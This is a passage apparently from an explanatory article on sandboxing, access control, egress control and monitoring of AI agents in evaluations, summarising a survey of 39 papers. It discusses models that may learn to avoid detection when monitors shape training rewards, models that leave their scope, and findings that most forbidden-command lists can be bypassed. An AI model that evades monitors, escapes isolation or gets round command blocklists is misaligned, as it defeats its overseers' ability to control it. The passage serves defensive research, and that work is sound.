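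Some layers also prevent developers from running the tests they want. Anthropic's filters against hacking trigger within the first 7,000 tokens of these exercises, largely because the instructions describe an attack. Evaluators therefore switch the filters off, which makes isolation, egress control and monitoring more important in those tests. Removing internet access also makes a test less like a real attack. Anthropic still allows internet access in some evaluations of unreleased models, but first works with the evaluator to determine whether they can reliably detect and stop a model that leaves its scope.

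If a monitor's decisions affect rewards during training, the model may learn to avoid detection rather than to behave well. Anthropic modified its blocking classifier for training to avoid creating this incentive.

Researchers know little about how well different layers work together. Among 39 papers, Rashidi found five on isolation and six on access control, but none of these compared the two on a shared benchmark. Only one of the 39 dealt mainly with egress control, and none of the access-control papers addressed unrequested actions that an agent's permissions allow.

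The papers on enforcement also generally assume that somebody has written the right policy. This assumption is doubtful, because one study in the survey examined 1,709 lists of forbidden commands from real projects and found that 69.0% to 98.6% could be bypassed, depending on the type of bypass. Rashidi's search was not exhaustive, so it may have missed relevant comparisons.

Rashidi proposes testing several isolation and access-control systems against the same attacks, such as those in SandboxEscapeBench, to learn whether they can replace each other or work better together. The tests should include attacks on components that two layers share, because testing each layer against its own kind of attack, as Red Hat did, cannot show whether both would fail at once.
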